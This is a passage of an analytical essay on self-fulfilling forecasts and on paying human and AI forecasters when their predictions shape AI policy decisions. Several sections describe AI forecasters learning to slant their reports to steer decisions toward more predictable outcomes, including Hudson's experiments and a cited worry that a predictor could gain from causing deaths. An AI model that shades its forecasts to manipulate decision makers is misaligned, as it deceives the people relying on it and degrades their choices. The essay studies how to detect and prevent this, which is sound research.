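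Officials whose forecast was erased would also have to avoid asking anyone else for one. If they would put the same question to a second AI model, the first model would predict a world in which people had read the second model's answer. That answer could be self-fulfilling, which is what the erasure was supposed to prevent.

An easier variant is to ask an AI model what would happen if its answer had no effect, without actually hiding the answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking for the probability of an event supposing someone immediately deletes the output. It warns that if this supposition contradicts the model's training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid.

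### Choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the supposition becomes false as soon as someone reads the answer. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the forecast then describes conditions that no longer hold. Heitzig therefore prefers forecasts that account for their own publication, but these may have several fixed points, and whoever picks one influences the outcome. In the bank example, the choice between 0.1 and 0.9 largely decides whether the bank survives.

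In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a model so that the effects of its predictions never serve as a reward. According to Heitzig, their programme leaves the choice between fixed points to audited human judgement. Heitzig would remove that choice by having the model report a set of probabilities, which a rule determines in advance. For a simple question, and under some assumptions about how readers respond to ranges, the set is a range. One end is the chance of the event if the model gave no answer, and the other is the fixed point that repeated updating would reach from there. If the chance of a run on the bank were 0.7 without a forecast, the model would report a range from 0.7 to 0.9.

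This range omits 0.1, the self-fulfilling forecast that depositors would prefer. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every fixed point, but for the bank that range would span at least 0.1 to 0.9 and give readers very little information. A government would also need a rule for choosing between policies whose ranges overlap, and Heitzig notes that it is difficult to elicit sets of probabilities with proper scoring rules.

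## Whether trained AI models learn to steer decisions

The theorems describe a forecaster that always gives the report with the highest expected score, but training may not produce one. Training adjusts an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, in many small steps meant to improve its score on the training examples. Whether the trained model steers decisions depends on whether steering raised its score during training and on how it behaves in situations that the training didn't include.

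### Training on past events

Developers usually train AI forecasters on events that have already happened. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast each event as of one or more earlier dates, using only news articles available by then. Its reward was the Brier score, with deductions for badly formatted answers. All the events came after the model's release, so it could not have memorized the results. On later events, training cut the model's average Brier penalty from 0.731 to 0.626, out of a possible 2.

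In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved another model's Brier score by 27% with similar training. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. The trained model's penalty was 0.254, roughly matching the 0.256 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost.

None of these forecasts could influence the events, so steering could not have raised the score. But the training method can still distort what a model reports. Ye and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several forecasts for the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The standard version also divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of scores in the group. They prove that this division can change the probability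 that the model learns to report.

Suppose an event has a 0.6 chance of happening and the model's forecasts are all close to 0.6. Under the Brier score, their scores are spread 1.5 times as widely when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by this spread therefore shrinks the corrections from the cases where it doesn't happen. In large groups, the model learns as if the chance were about 0.69. As its forecasts rise, this apparent chance rises too, so the forecasts drift towards certainty. Ye and colleagues leave out the division because, in their experiments, it made the Brier score worse but hardly changed how often the model's favoured outcome occurred.

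### Training on live decisions

Now suppose a developer trains a model on decisions that its own forecasts influence. Let D(a) be the probability that the decision maker chooses option a, given the model's forecasts, and let s(a) be the model's expected score if that happens. The model's overall expected score is the sum of D(a) × s(a) over all the options. A small change in the forecasts changes this total by

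the sum of D(a) × (change in s(a)) + the sum of s(a) × (change in D(a))

Making the forecasts more or less accurate changes s(a), and shifting the choice changes D(a). Steering means raising the total by shifting the choice towards options with higher scores. What the model learns depends on whether its training accounts for the changes in D(a).

Ordinary gradient training ignores a forecast's effect on the decision. Once an outcome has occurred, the developer calculates how a slightly different forecast would have scored against that same outcome, even though a different forecast might have led to a different decision. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, repeating this step brings the forecasts to a fixed point, where the forecast matches the probabilities that result from announcing it, instead of to the highest-scoring forecast.

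Suppose the newspaper's model in the bank example, where the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, starts by forecasting a 0.3 chance of a run. Each round of retraining replaces its forecast with the chance that the last forecast produced. The forecast falls to 0.246, then to 0.195, and approaches 0.1. If the model starts at 0.7, the forecast climbs towards 0.9. It never settles at 1, the forecast with the best expected Brier score. The starting point determines which fixed point the model reaches, so retraining can still ruin the bank, but it doesn't select for the more predictable result.

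Retraining also works well for conditional forecasts if the decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of retraining on enough data then makes the forecasts correct for every option, and that further rounds don't change them. The proof assumes that the forecasts affect the outcome only through the choice and that the choice is not itself evidence about the outcome.

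Under the max rule, some options may never produce data. Suppose an agency repeatedly faces the same choice between option A, with a 0.6 chance of success, and option B, with a 0.2 chance. If the model starts with forecasts of 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, the agency tries B, and the results lower the forecast for B toward 0.2. The agency then switches to A, and the model learns that A's chance is 0.6. But if the model starts with 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, the agency always chooses B, the results confirm the 0.2, and nothing corrects the 0.1. The agency ends up with the same false forecast and the same worse option as it would with a steering model, even though training never rewarded the error.

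Other training methods do reward steering. A policy gradient method has the model try various forecasts and makes the ones that scored well more likely, whatever the reason they scored well. If a forecast scored well because it led the decision maker to choose an option with a predictable outcome, the model learns to repeat it. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the same happens if a developer trains a model to estimate the score each possible forecast would earn and then uses the forecast with the highest estimate.

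Developers already train forecasters with GRPO. Because it is a policy gradient method, it could teach steering if they applied it to live decisions. Whether it would do so depends on how they score the group. Suppose half of a model's forecasts for A and B are honest, at 0.6 and 0.2, and the other half understate A at 0.1. The expected Brier scores, relative to the group's average, are as follows.

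| How the developer scores the group | Honest forecasts | False forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecast drives its own simulated decision | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| All face one real decision, driven by an honest forecast | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| All face one real decision, driven by a false forecast | 0 | 0 |

Training in a simulator that runs a separate decision for each forecast teaches the model to lie. If a group of sampled forecasts instead shares a single real decision, subtracting the group's average score from each forecast's score has the same effect as Hudson's zero-sum scoring, with the model's own samples as rivals, and training favours honesty. This protection is weaker for models that search for evidence, because their samples may find different articles, and the zero-sum theorems assume that rivals have the same information.

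### Four routes to steering

A model could learn to steer decisions even if its developer never trains it through its effect on them. Hudson describes four ways this could happen. Hudson also cites *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 paper written with Hubinger and others, for the most extreme version of the danger, in which a powerful predictor has an incentive to cause human deaths because dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

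A model could steer decisions by searching internally. Before answering, it could consider several forecasts, predict how the decision maker would respond to each, and give the one with the highest expected score. A developer might build in this search, or the model might learn it. Current language models reason at length before answering, so they could probably compare forecasts this way, but that doesn't show that they do.

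Selection between models can also favour steering, even if each model's training rewards only accuracy. Suppose an agency faces many choices like the one between A and B and hires two AI vendors to advise on separate sets of them. One vendor's model is honest, and the other's happens to understate the prospects of less predictable options. The honest model averages a Brier score of −0.24 and the other a better −0.16, so the agency renews its contract with the vendor whose model steers. The agency could avoid this by having both models forecast the same decisions, because both would then face the same uncertainty.

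Developers make similar selections automatically. In population-based training, for example, they train many versions of a model in parallel and copy the most successful ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike warned in 2020 that such searches create hidden incentives. In their small experiments, such a search could lead a learner to exploit changes it had caused in its own data. Oesterheld and colleagues apply the point to forecasting. If a developer searches for the learning method with the best total score, the search will favour methods that exploit the forecasts' influence, even if the developer meant each update to ignore it.

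A model trained entirely on past events could start to steer when people use it for decisions. For past events, reporting one's belief and reporting whatever will score best produce the same forecast, so the training data cannot show which of the two a model has learned. The two can differ only when a forecast can affect its own score. Training on past events never rewards a model for working out how people will react to its forecast, which is a reason to expect honesty. But a general-purpose language model may have learned to pursue high scores from other training, in which its actions did affect the results. This route to steering is the most relevant to current AI forecasters, because developers train them on past events and customers then use them to make decisions.

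The remaining possibility Hudson raises is that developers will build powerful models by methods other than gradient training. For instance, an evolutionary search that keeps the highest-scoring models would select for anything that raises their scores, including influence on decisions.

### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested what small neural networks learn when training takes account of their effect on the decision. In each simulated decision, eight variables described the context, and the decision maker chose among eight actions, each of which could lead to any of eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes. The decision maker had randomly generated preferences and used a softmax rule, which gives every action some chance but favours those with higher expected utility. If it received more than one forecast for an action, it used the most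 favourable.

Hudson used the log score to train other networks to predict the outcomes. Because the decision maker was a known formula, Hudson could calculate how any change in a forecast would change the choice, and included this effect in the training. The softmax rule gives every action some chance of being chosen, but Hudson did not divide the scores by the probability of the chosen action, so a network could still raise its expected score by steering the decision.

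The first experiment compared untreated training with two forms of zero-sum training. In the exact form, a model competes against an identical copy of itself. In the other form, the model makes two forecasts that compete against each other. The forecasts differ slightly because of dropout, which switches off a random part of the network for each one. Both forms treat the rival forecast as fixed while updating the model. Hudson also applied dropout to the untreated model, so that dropout would not explain any difference in the results.

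When a model competes against an identical copy of itself, the two scores are always equal. But the copy's forecast stays fixed during the update, so training still rewards a more accurate forecast and doesn't reward shifting the choice.

| Training | Accuracy weighted by the chance of each action | Accuracy averaged over all actions | Decision maker's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Rose the most | Rose, then fell sharply | Levelled off early |
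| Zero-sum, both forms | Rose | Rose | Kept rising |

Someone who checked only the forecasts for chosen actions would have judged the untreated model the best of the three. Its steering worsened as training went on. When its forecast for an action was inaccurate, it could raise its score by making the action look bad, so the decision maker would rarely choose it. Training also discouraged the model from correcting such a forecast if the correction would make the action more attractive.

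In the second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer and tried to remove the behaviour, comparing the two zero-sum methods with training that ignored the effect on the decision, as training on past events does. The exact method performed much like ignoring the effect, because the updates are nearly identical. The dropout method reduced steering faster and further, and the decision maker gained the most from it. Hudson suspects that dropout did better because its varied forecasts led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions. This is plausible, because retraining can hardly correct a pessimistic forecast for an action that the decision maker almost never tries.

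Hudson repeated the experiments with several changes, including averaging the forecasts, using the Brier score, adding more competitors and never choosing actions with below-median expected utility. None made a major difference to the results. Neither did training the models on historical data first, which suggests that starting out honest does not protect a model from later training that rewards steering.

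Hudson designed this environment to produce steering, so it cannot show how often steering would arise by accident. No developer can calculate exactly how a real government would respond to a slightly different forecast. The experiments do show that a model can learn to steer without elaborate reasoning, since small networks learned it from the gradient alone. They also show that zero-sum training works in practice when the competing forecasts come from the same network. They don't test whether a model trained only on past events would begin to steer once its forecasts influenced decisions.

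### Current forecasters and the missing test

AI models are now roughly as accurate as expert human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same limitation.

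Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, similarly reports that ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking, ahead of every bot.

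These results concern questions on which the forecasts have little or no effect. No published study appears to have tested whether a current language model slants its forecasts when they determine which option a decision maker chooses.

The closest work examines other kinds of misreporting. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) asked five leading models to predict how well various research ideas would work, including ideas the models had proposed. It found no evidence that they overrated their own ideas. This is mildly reassuring about bias towards an option, but the researchers already had the results, so the models could not improve their scores by influencing which experiments were run.

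*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a method that researchers could adapt. A model states probabilities in one conversation and acts in the same situation in a separate one. The method then tests whether a nearly rational decision maker could hold the stated beliefs and still act as the model did. A model that gave a government one forecast but acted on another when its own success was at stake would fail such a test.

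Researchers could test for steering directly by telling a model that it will receive a Brier score on the option chosen, then comparing its forecasts when they determine the choice with its forecasts when a coin toss does. A model that steers to improve its score would understate the better option's chances of success when the two options' true chances are 0.6 and 0.2, but not when they are 0.9 and 0.7, because in the second case the better option is also the more predictable one. A model that disliked an option or wanted to please the user would have no reason to follow this pattern. Even a clear finding of no steering would apply only to the models tested, and developers would have to repeat the test after any further training on live decisions.

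### Predictors without a stake in the outcome

Some researchers hope to train predictors in a way that never gives them a reason to steer. The best-known proposal is Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which presented the original version, argued that the model should have no freedom to choose its output, because the only acceptable answer would be its best estimate of a conditional probability.

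Bengio and colleagues have since set out stricter training requirements, including a rule that the effects of a prediction never serve as a reward. This rule excludes reinforcement learning on live decisions and prevents developers from choosing between saved versions of a model by comparing their errors after deployment. Developers may still record outcomes and include them in the data for a later training run.

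These rules would stop a developer from training a model through its effect on decisions and from selecting models that steer them. They would not show how policies that nobody adopts would have turned out, so the predictor would have to infer that from other evidence.

The proposal also addresses imitation, a route to steering that Hudson does not list. Human advisers sometimes shade their forecasts, and a model that learns to continue human text might do the same. Scientist AI's training data would therefore record most text as a claim that someone made, which may or may not be true. A government could then ask how likely an incident is under licensing and get an estimate of that probability, rather than a prediction of what an adviser would say.

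Internal search is harder to rule out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that part of a model might work towards a goal of its own, giving coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter most for safety. They argue that training is very unlikely to produce such a model. Under their theorem, the probability of obtaining a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. They group randomly initialized predictors by how well they fit the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

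These two numbers are invented, and the bound is useful only if the real ones are small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require either many coordinated errors or very large ones. Steering a single policy choice may require much less. If licensing has a 0.45 chance of success and voluntary reporting 0.40, a forecaster can reverse the choice by understating licensing's chance by slightly more than 0.05. The theorem gives little assurance about such close decisions, so there the proposal relies mainly on its separate argument that the training makes predictions accurate. LawZero, where Bengio is developing Scientist AI, describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

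A developer that follows these rules also cannot stop its customers from selecting a predictor that steers, as the agency with two vendors did.

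## Applying the results to real AI policy choices

Forecasters can gain by steering a decision only if they are paid for accuracy and the decision follows their forecasts. The public forecasting exercises on AI policy appear to have met neither condition. Their participants therefore had little reason to steer, but they also had no financial incentive to be accurate.

### What forecasters have answered so far

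The most detailed exercise concerns biological weapons. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. It asked them for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI abilities and safeguards would change that probability. The experts' median answers included the following.

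| Supposition | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies prevent users from bypassing their models' safeguards, and the law requires screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

A selection effect doesn't seem to have distorted these answers much, since the forecasts fell sharply when the experts assumed the safeguards were in force. The published summary doesn't describe any payment for accuracy or any decision maker who had agreed to act on the answers.

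Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. That met one of the forecasting conditions, so the relevant forecast became 1.5% instead of 0.3%. The outcome in 2028 will provide little evidence about which number was better, because a year without an epidemic is very likely under both.

The institute has since checked forecasts on a related question. In 2025, an organization called Active Site ran a randomized trial of how much access to language models improves people's laboratory skills, and forecasters predicted the result. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, superforecasters were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of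 the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that such an outbreak would be twice as likely if a later trial found a fivefold improvement. The trial could not test this predicted link between laboratory skill and outbreaks.

In an earlier project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events that would change people's minds about AI risk. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how far it would shift their forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from two forecasting sites.

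The project's forecasts estimate how learning that an event had happened would change expectations, which is useful for finding warning signs but not for choosing policies. A popular question about restrictions on computing power reached only 0.13% of the maximum possible informativeness, compared with 6.34% for a question about AI causing large-scale deaths. Restrictions could still be effective, because a selection effect could cancel out their benefit in the forecast.

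In 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus held a two-day workshop on AI policy with the Future of Life Institute, which had recently published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. About 20 people took part, with an average of five or six answering each question. They gave a median probability of 51% or 68%, depending on policy towards computing hardware, that more than ten organizations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. With so few people per question, one changed answer could move a median considerably, and Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience". The workshop was meant to identify promising policies, and no government had committed to following its results.

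In the largest recent exercise on economic policy, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents predicted how much each of six policies would change economic growth and the share of adults in the labour force, both under their overall expectations and assuming rapid AI progress. The researchers paid experts $100 an hour and superforecasters $60. They also offered prizes of up to $500 for the best written reasoning, but did not pay for accuracy.

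Asking how much a policy would change an outcome avoids the selection effect, but the answer can't be scored, because nobody can observe the same economy both with and without the policy. Karger and colleagues note a problem similar to the selection effect in their AI scenarios. They point out that a world with rapid AI progress probably differs from one with slow progress in other ways, so the gap between the two forecasts is not purely the effect of AI.

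Other exercises forecast whether a policy will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* included the chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. One consensus forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page was a 20% chance that the United States or Britain would give tax incentives before 2029 to companies whose AI models pass an independent security audit. Such forecasts are easy to score after the deadline and can help a campaigner decide where to focus, but they don't show whether the policy would make AI safer.

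Some forecasting groups also advise governments and AI companies in confidence, so the public exercises may not include the most influential forecasts.

### Rare disasters and late payments

Under the Brier score, a forecaster gains by steering the choice towards the worse policy only if the two policies' chances of success add up to less than 1. When success means avoiding a rare disaster, those chances add up to nearly 2. The safer policy is then also the more predictable one, so rewarding accuracy does not favour the worse choice. In the biological example, an honest forecaster expects a score of about −0.004 with the safeguards and −0.012 without them.

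But it hardly rewards accuracy either. Someone who believes the 0.4% figure and reports 1.25% lowers their expected score by about 0.00007. If the payment ranged from $0 for the worst possible score to $1,000 for a perfect one, the false report would cost the forecaster seven cents. A forecaster with even a slight stake in the decision would ignore the score.

Forecasters have a worse incentive when a disaster would leave nobody to pay them. Suppose a government promises to score forecasts of human extinction in 2100. It can pay only if people survive, in which case the Brier score is −f², where f is the reported chance of extinction. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting zero, whatever they believe. The log score also rewards reporting zero.

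The government could instead pay the forecaster now and demand repayment with a premium if humanity survives. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 1% would accept a premium of about 1%. But ordinary interest over several decades would be many times larger, so the terms a forecaster accepted would depend more on their need for money than on their estimate of the risk from AI.

Paying for a recommendation is more robust. An adviser whose fixed share pays out only on survival is owed nothing after a catastrophe, so it doesn't matter that nobody could pay then. But the adviser has to care about a payment that may arrive decades later.

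Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. According to the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, it worked as well as ordinary scoring when researchers tested it on the effects of Covid-19 policies. It also lets the government score the forecasts for every option immediately, including those it later rejects, so a forecaster cannot earn more by changing which option the government chooses.

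However, reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, whether or not the shared view is correct. According to the essay, forecasters with little evidence may start from the medians of an earlier exercise. If everyone expects the others to exaggerate the benefits of licensing, each forecaster scores best by exaggerating too.

Vague wording causes problems even when nobody tries to steer the policy choice. Two people who agree about the effect of every possible "hardware policy" can give different forecasts because they expect a legislature to pass different versions. A government can give forecasters the exact text of a proposed rule, but their forecasts may no longer apply if the legislature amends it.

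### Which AI policies could a government randomize?

Random selection makes honest forecasts of rejected options possible, but it is practical only where a government makes many similar choices and can tolerate a bad one. Audits are the best candidate. An agency that cannot inspect every AI model or data centre could randomly choose which ones to inspect and which inspection method to use for each. This need not be unfair, since every company faces the same odds.

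The agency needs enough cases to detect a policy's effect. Suppose a new inspection method cuts the share of companies that conceal a serious fault from 20% to 10%. By a standard calculation, the agency would need about 200 cases with the new method and 200 with the old one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so the agency would have to randomize smaller units, such as individual models, incident reports or orders for synthetic DNA.

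A staggered rollout suits a rule that the government intends to apply to everyone eventually. The government could draw lots to decide which companies must comply this year and which next year, then compare the two groups during the first year. This works well for a reporting requirement among many small companies that use AI. Among leading developers, a rule that slows one company may encourage its rivals to hurry, and the comparison would then exaggerate the rule's benefit. Pilot schemes, such as training for inspectors or grants for safety research, are less prone to this problem because they affect rivals less.

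A national pause, at the other extreme, is poorly suited to randomization. It happens once, affects every domestic developer and perhaps foreign ones, and would be very hard to defend if the government chose it by lottery. Regional pauses would be little better as an experiment, since developers could move their training runs elsewhere. A government could instead randomize parts of the system that a pause would need. For example, it could hide simulated training runs in randomly chosen data centres and see whether inspectors find them.

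Forecasts can help a government decide which trials to run. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave language models the plans of economic studies and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. The forecasts were substantially better than predicting no effect or the average effect from other papers, and the models' uncertainty ranges contained the true result about as often as they should. An AI model could therefore replace the traders in Dynomight's scheme for running a random few of many proposed trials. Forecasts for AI policy would probably be less accurate at first, because there are far fewer past trials to learn from than in economics.

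A lottery can cause more bad choices than the manipulation it is supposed to prevent. Teschner and colleagues also tested lone traders against a computer that chose between the urns by a lottery favouring the higher-priced one. Pricing errors were as large as when the computer always took the higher-priced urn, and the computer chose the worse urn 40.2% of the time instead of 21.8%. This was not a fair test of Chen and colleagues' scheme, because the traders did not know the probabilities, and Teschner and colleagues do not mention adjusting the payments for them.

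### Forecasters who care which policy wins

The people who know most about AI often have a stake in its regulation. AI lab staff may own shares in the company a law would restrict, and campaigners may have spent years arguing for that law. Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* describes compensation rules that pay such people an ordinary proper score, minus whatever they personally gain from the decision or plus whatever they lose.

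Suppose a government will require screening of DNA orders if a forecast gives at least a 50% chance that a foreign developer will release a model with dangerous biological skills within a year. The forecaster works for a company that sells synthetic DNA, believes the chance is 60%, and would lose the equivalent of 0.3 on the Brier score scale if screening became compulsory. These numbers are invented.

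| Report | Screening required? | Expected Brier score | Loss from screening | Total without compensation | Total with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Yes | −0.24 | −0.30 | −0.54 | −0.24 |
| Just under 0.5 | No | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Without compensation, the forecaster does better by understating the danger. If the government pays the forecaster 0.3 whenever it requires screening, the forecaster's payoff depends only on the accuracy of the forecast. Boutilier proves that every compensation rule that makes honesty optimal has this form, a proper score minus the forecaster's interest in the decision taken. The government doesn't have to reveal its threshold in advance, as long as it promises to make the correct adjustment for whatever decision it takes.

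The government has to know the size of the forecaster's interest. If the forecaster's loss from screening is 0.4 and the government pays 0.3, the forecaster still gains 0.1 by preventing screening. Understating a belief of p as just under 0.5 lowers the expected Brier score by (p − 0.5)², so the forecaster will do it for any belief between 0.5 and about 0.82. Multiplying the Brier score by ten narrows this range to between 0.5 and 0.6, where the government is nearly indifferent anyway. Boutilier derives general limits of this kind and shows that the penalty for misreporting needs to be steep only near the points where the decision changes.

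Experts may also refuse to take part. If the government is likely to do nothing without a forecast, the DNA company's employee would rather stay silent, because honest participation has an expected value of −0.24 and silence has a value of 0. A fixed fee of 0.25 would solve this, because the employee would then never expect to lose by taking part. A campaigner who wants screening would have to pay the government 0.3 whenever it required screening, unless the fee covered that payment too.

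In Boutilier's model, the predicted event does not depend on the decision. For example, a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony asks a weather forecaster related to the hall's owner. Rain is equally likely either way, and everyone will see whether it rains. The foreign release in the DNA example is similar. The effect of licensing on AI incidents is different, because the government will see the outcome only under the policy it adopts. The government would first need a payment that makes a disinterested forecaster honest, and could then subtract the value of the forecaster's personal interest from that payment.

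Compensation seems workable for an academic with a small consulting contract. The staff of a leading AI developer could have an enormous financial stake in a safety law, and voters would probably object to the government compensating them for their losses. Boutilier advises decision makers to look for experts who have little at stake or whose interests are already close to the decision maker's. A government can still require developers to disclose test results and incident records, then ask other people to make the forecasts.

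### Can interested traders manipulate a market?

In a market, a trader with a stake in the decision may be willing to lose money on bets to move the price. Early laboratory experiments suggested that this would achieve little. In the experiments behind *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, some traders received a bonus when outside observers made a particular forecast. These traders tried to push prices toward that forecast, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. The manipulators also earned trading profits, so a failed attempt cost them money.

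Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) gave manipulators a stronger motive in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. Eight ordinary traders bought and sold an asset worth either 100 or nothing, and each had a clue that was right two thirds of the time. Observers watched the trading and divided a budget between the two outcomes. In some rounds, a manipulator with plenty of cash knew the true value and earned money only when observers backed the wrong outcome. These manipulators misled the observers and could destroy the market's ability to combine the traders' clues.

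Deck and colleagues designed the experiment to favour manipulation, and they ran only one session under each set of conditions. The manipulators mainly affected completed trades, while outstanding offers to buy and sell remained informative. Porter found that when manipulators were present and observers saw only a summary of trade prices, the observers did no better than a coin flip. A government that uses a decision market should therefore look at the full record of offers, not just the closing price.

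Evidence from a working market is also mixed. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) took 817 markets on Manifold and, at random, bet the price up by five percentage points, bet it down by five, or left it alone. Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly within the first week, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders and more activity were harder to manipulate, as were those where another site offered a price for the same question.

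A conditional market on an AI policy would probably lack these protections. It would be specialized, its question might not appear on any other site, and traders could wait years for a payout. A five-point shift would be enough to reverse a choice between policies priced at 0.55 and 0.52. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their price changes lasted partly because the new prices still looked plausible, so the effects of larger bets might not last.

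Suspicion of manipulation can do harm even when nobody attempts it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021, later published as *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*) studied managers who could use market prices to choose a policy. Managers underused the information in prices when manipulators were present, and merely suspecting manipulation also led them to choose worse policies. Ministers who know that AI companies can trade in a market may likewise ignore its prices when they are accurate.

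### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises a more basic problem than dishonesty. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and many smaller impacts. Human extinction from AI has neither a comparable record nor a reliable theory. The essay concludes that forecasts of this risk are guesses, and that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on guesses it cannot justify to them.

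The essay's main evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. After months of discussion, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave 0.12% or less.

A good track record cannot settle such a disagreement. The essay compares a forecaster who always reports the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. Their scores differ only on very unlikely events, so telling them apart with confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score. These figures assume that the two forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts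 would be enough. An AI model could make that many, but its success on ordinary rare events would still be weak evidence that its extinction forecasts are accurate.

The best reply to the essay is that a government still has to judge the risk even if it refuses to put a number on it. If the evidence is poor, doing nothing is also a decision based on a guess. The essay itself argues that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader answered that someone who considers the forecasts unreliable has no basis for being confident of that either.

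Governments can also choose between policies by comparing their effects on risk, without an accurate probability of extinction. People who disagree about the overall danger may agree on that comparison. In the biological survey, experts and superforecasters both expected the safeguards to remove most of the risk that AI would add. Their agreement doesn't prove them right, but it gives a government a reason to act that holds whether the baseline is 0.3% or ten times smaller. Another reader of the essay made the related point that the usual headline figure, a single probability of doom, doesn't show what any particular policy would change.

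The objection therefore holds against using an extinction probability as a precise input to a cost-benefit calculation. It is much weaker against forecasts of measurable steps towards a disaster, and the essay accepts forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. A government can follow the model of the laboratory trial by testing how much AI helps novices, scoring the forecasters on the result, and then arguing openly about how much that help raises the risk of an epidemic.

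### Matching methods to questions

These results suggest different methods for different kinds of AI policy question.

| Question | Workable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| When will foreign AI models reach a dangerous ability? | An ordinary scoring rule, with compensation for any known interest | The government's choice has little effect on the answer, and everyone will see it |
| What will a planned trial find? | An ordinary scoring rule | The trial goes ahead whatever the forecasts are |
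| Which inspection methods or grants work best? | Random tests of a few options, with adjusted payments | There are many choices, and a poor one does little harm |
| Which version of a safety rule should an agency adopt? | A share in the result for one adviser, then an accuracy score for another | The agency can take the best option and still get a detailed forecast for it |
| Should a country pause AI training? | A panel with fixed fees and published reasoning | Nobody can randomize the choice or observe the alternative |
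| How likely is extinction under each policy? | The same kind of panel, mainly for comparisons | No payment can reward an accurate warning after the event |

For the safety rule, the agency needs an outcome it can measure within a few years and that the adviser cannot easily hide. If the agency doesn't trust its own measure of success, it can use zero-sum scoring instead, as long as its advisers have the same information.

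A fixed fee gives panel members no reason to steer the decision to improve their scores, but it doesn't remove their personal interests or reward effort. The government can choose members with good records on related questions, publish their interests and ask them to explain their forecasts. Before deciding on a pause, it should tell them which warning signs it has seen and ask them to estimate the risk in that situation with and without a pause. It can also ask for forecasts it will be able to check whether or not it chooses a pause, such as whether inspectors will find a hidden training run in a test. It should give less weight to the pause forecasts of members who do badly on those questions.
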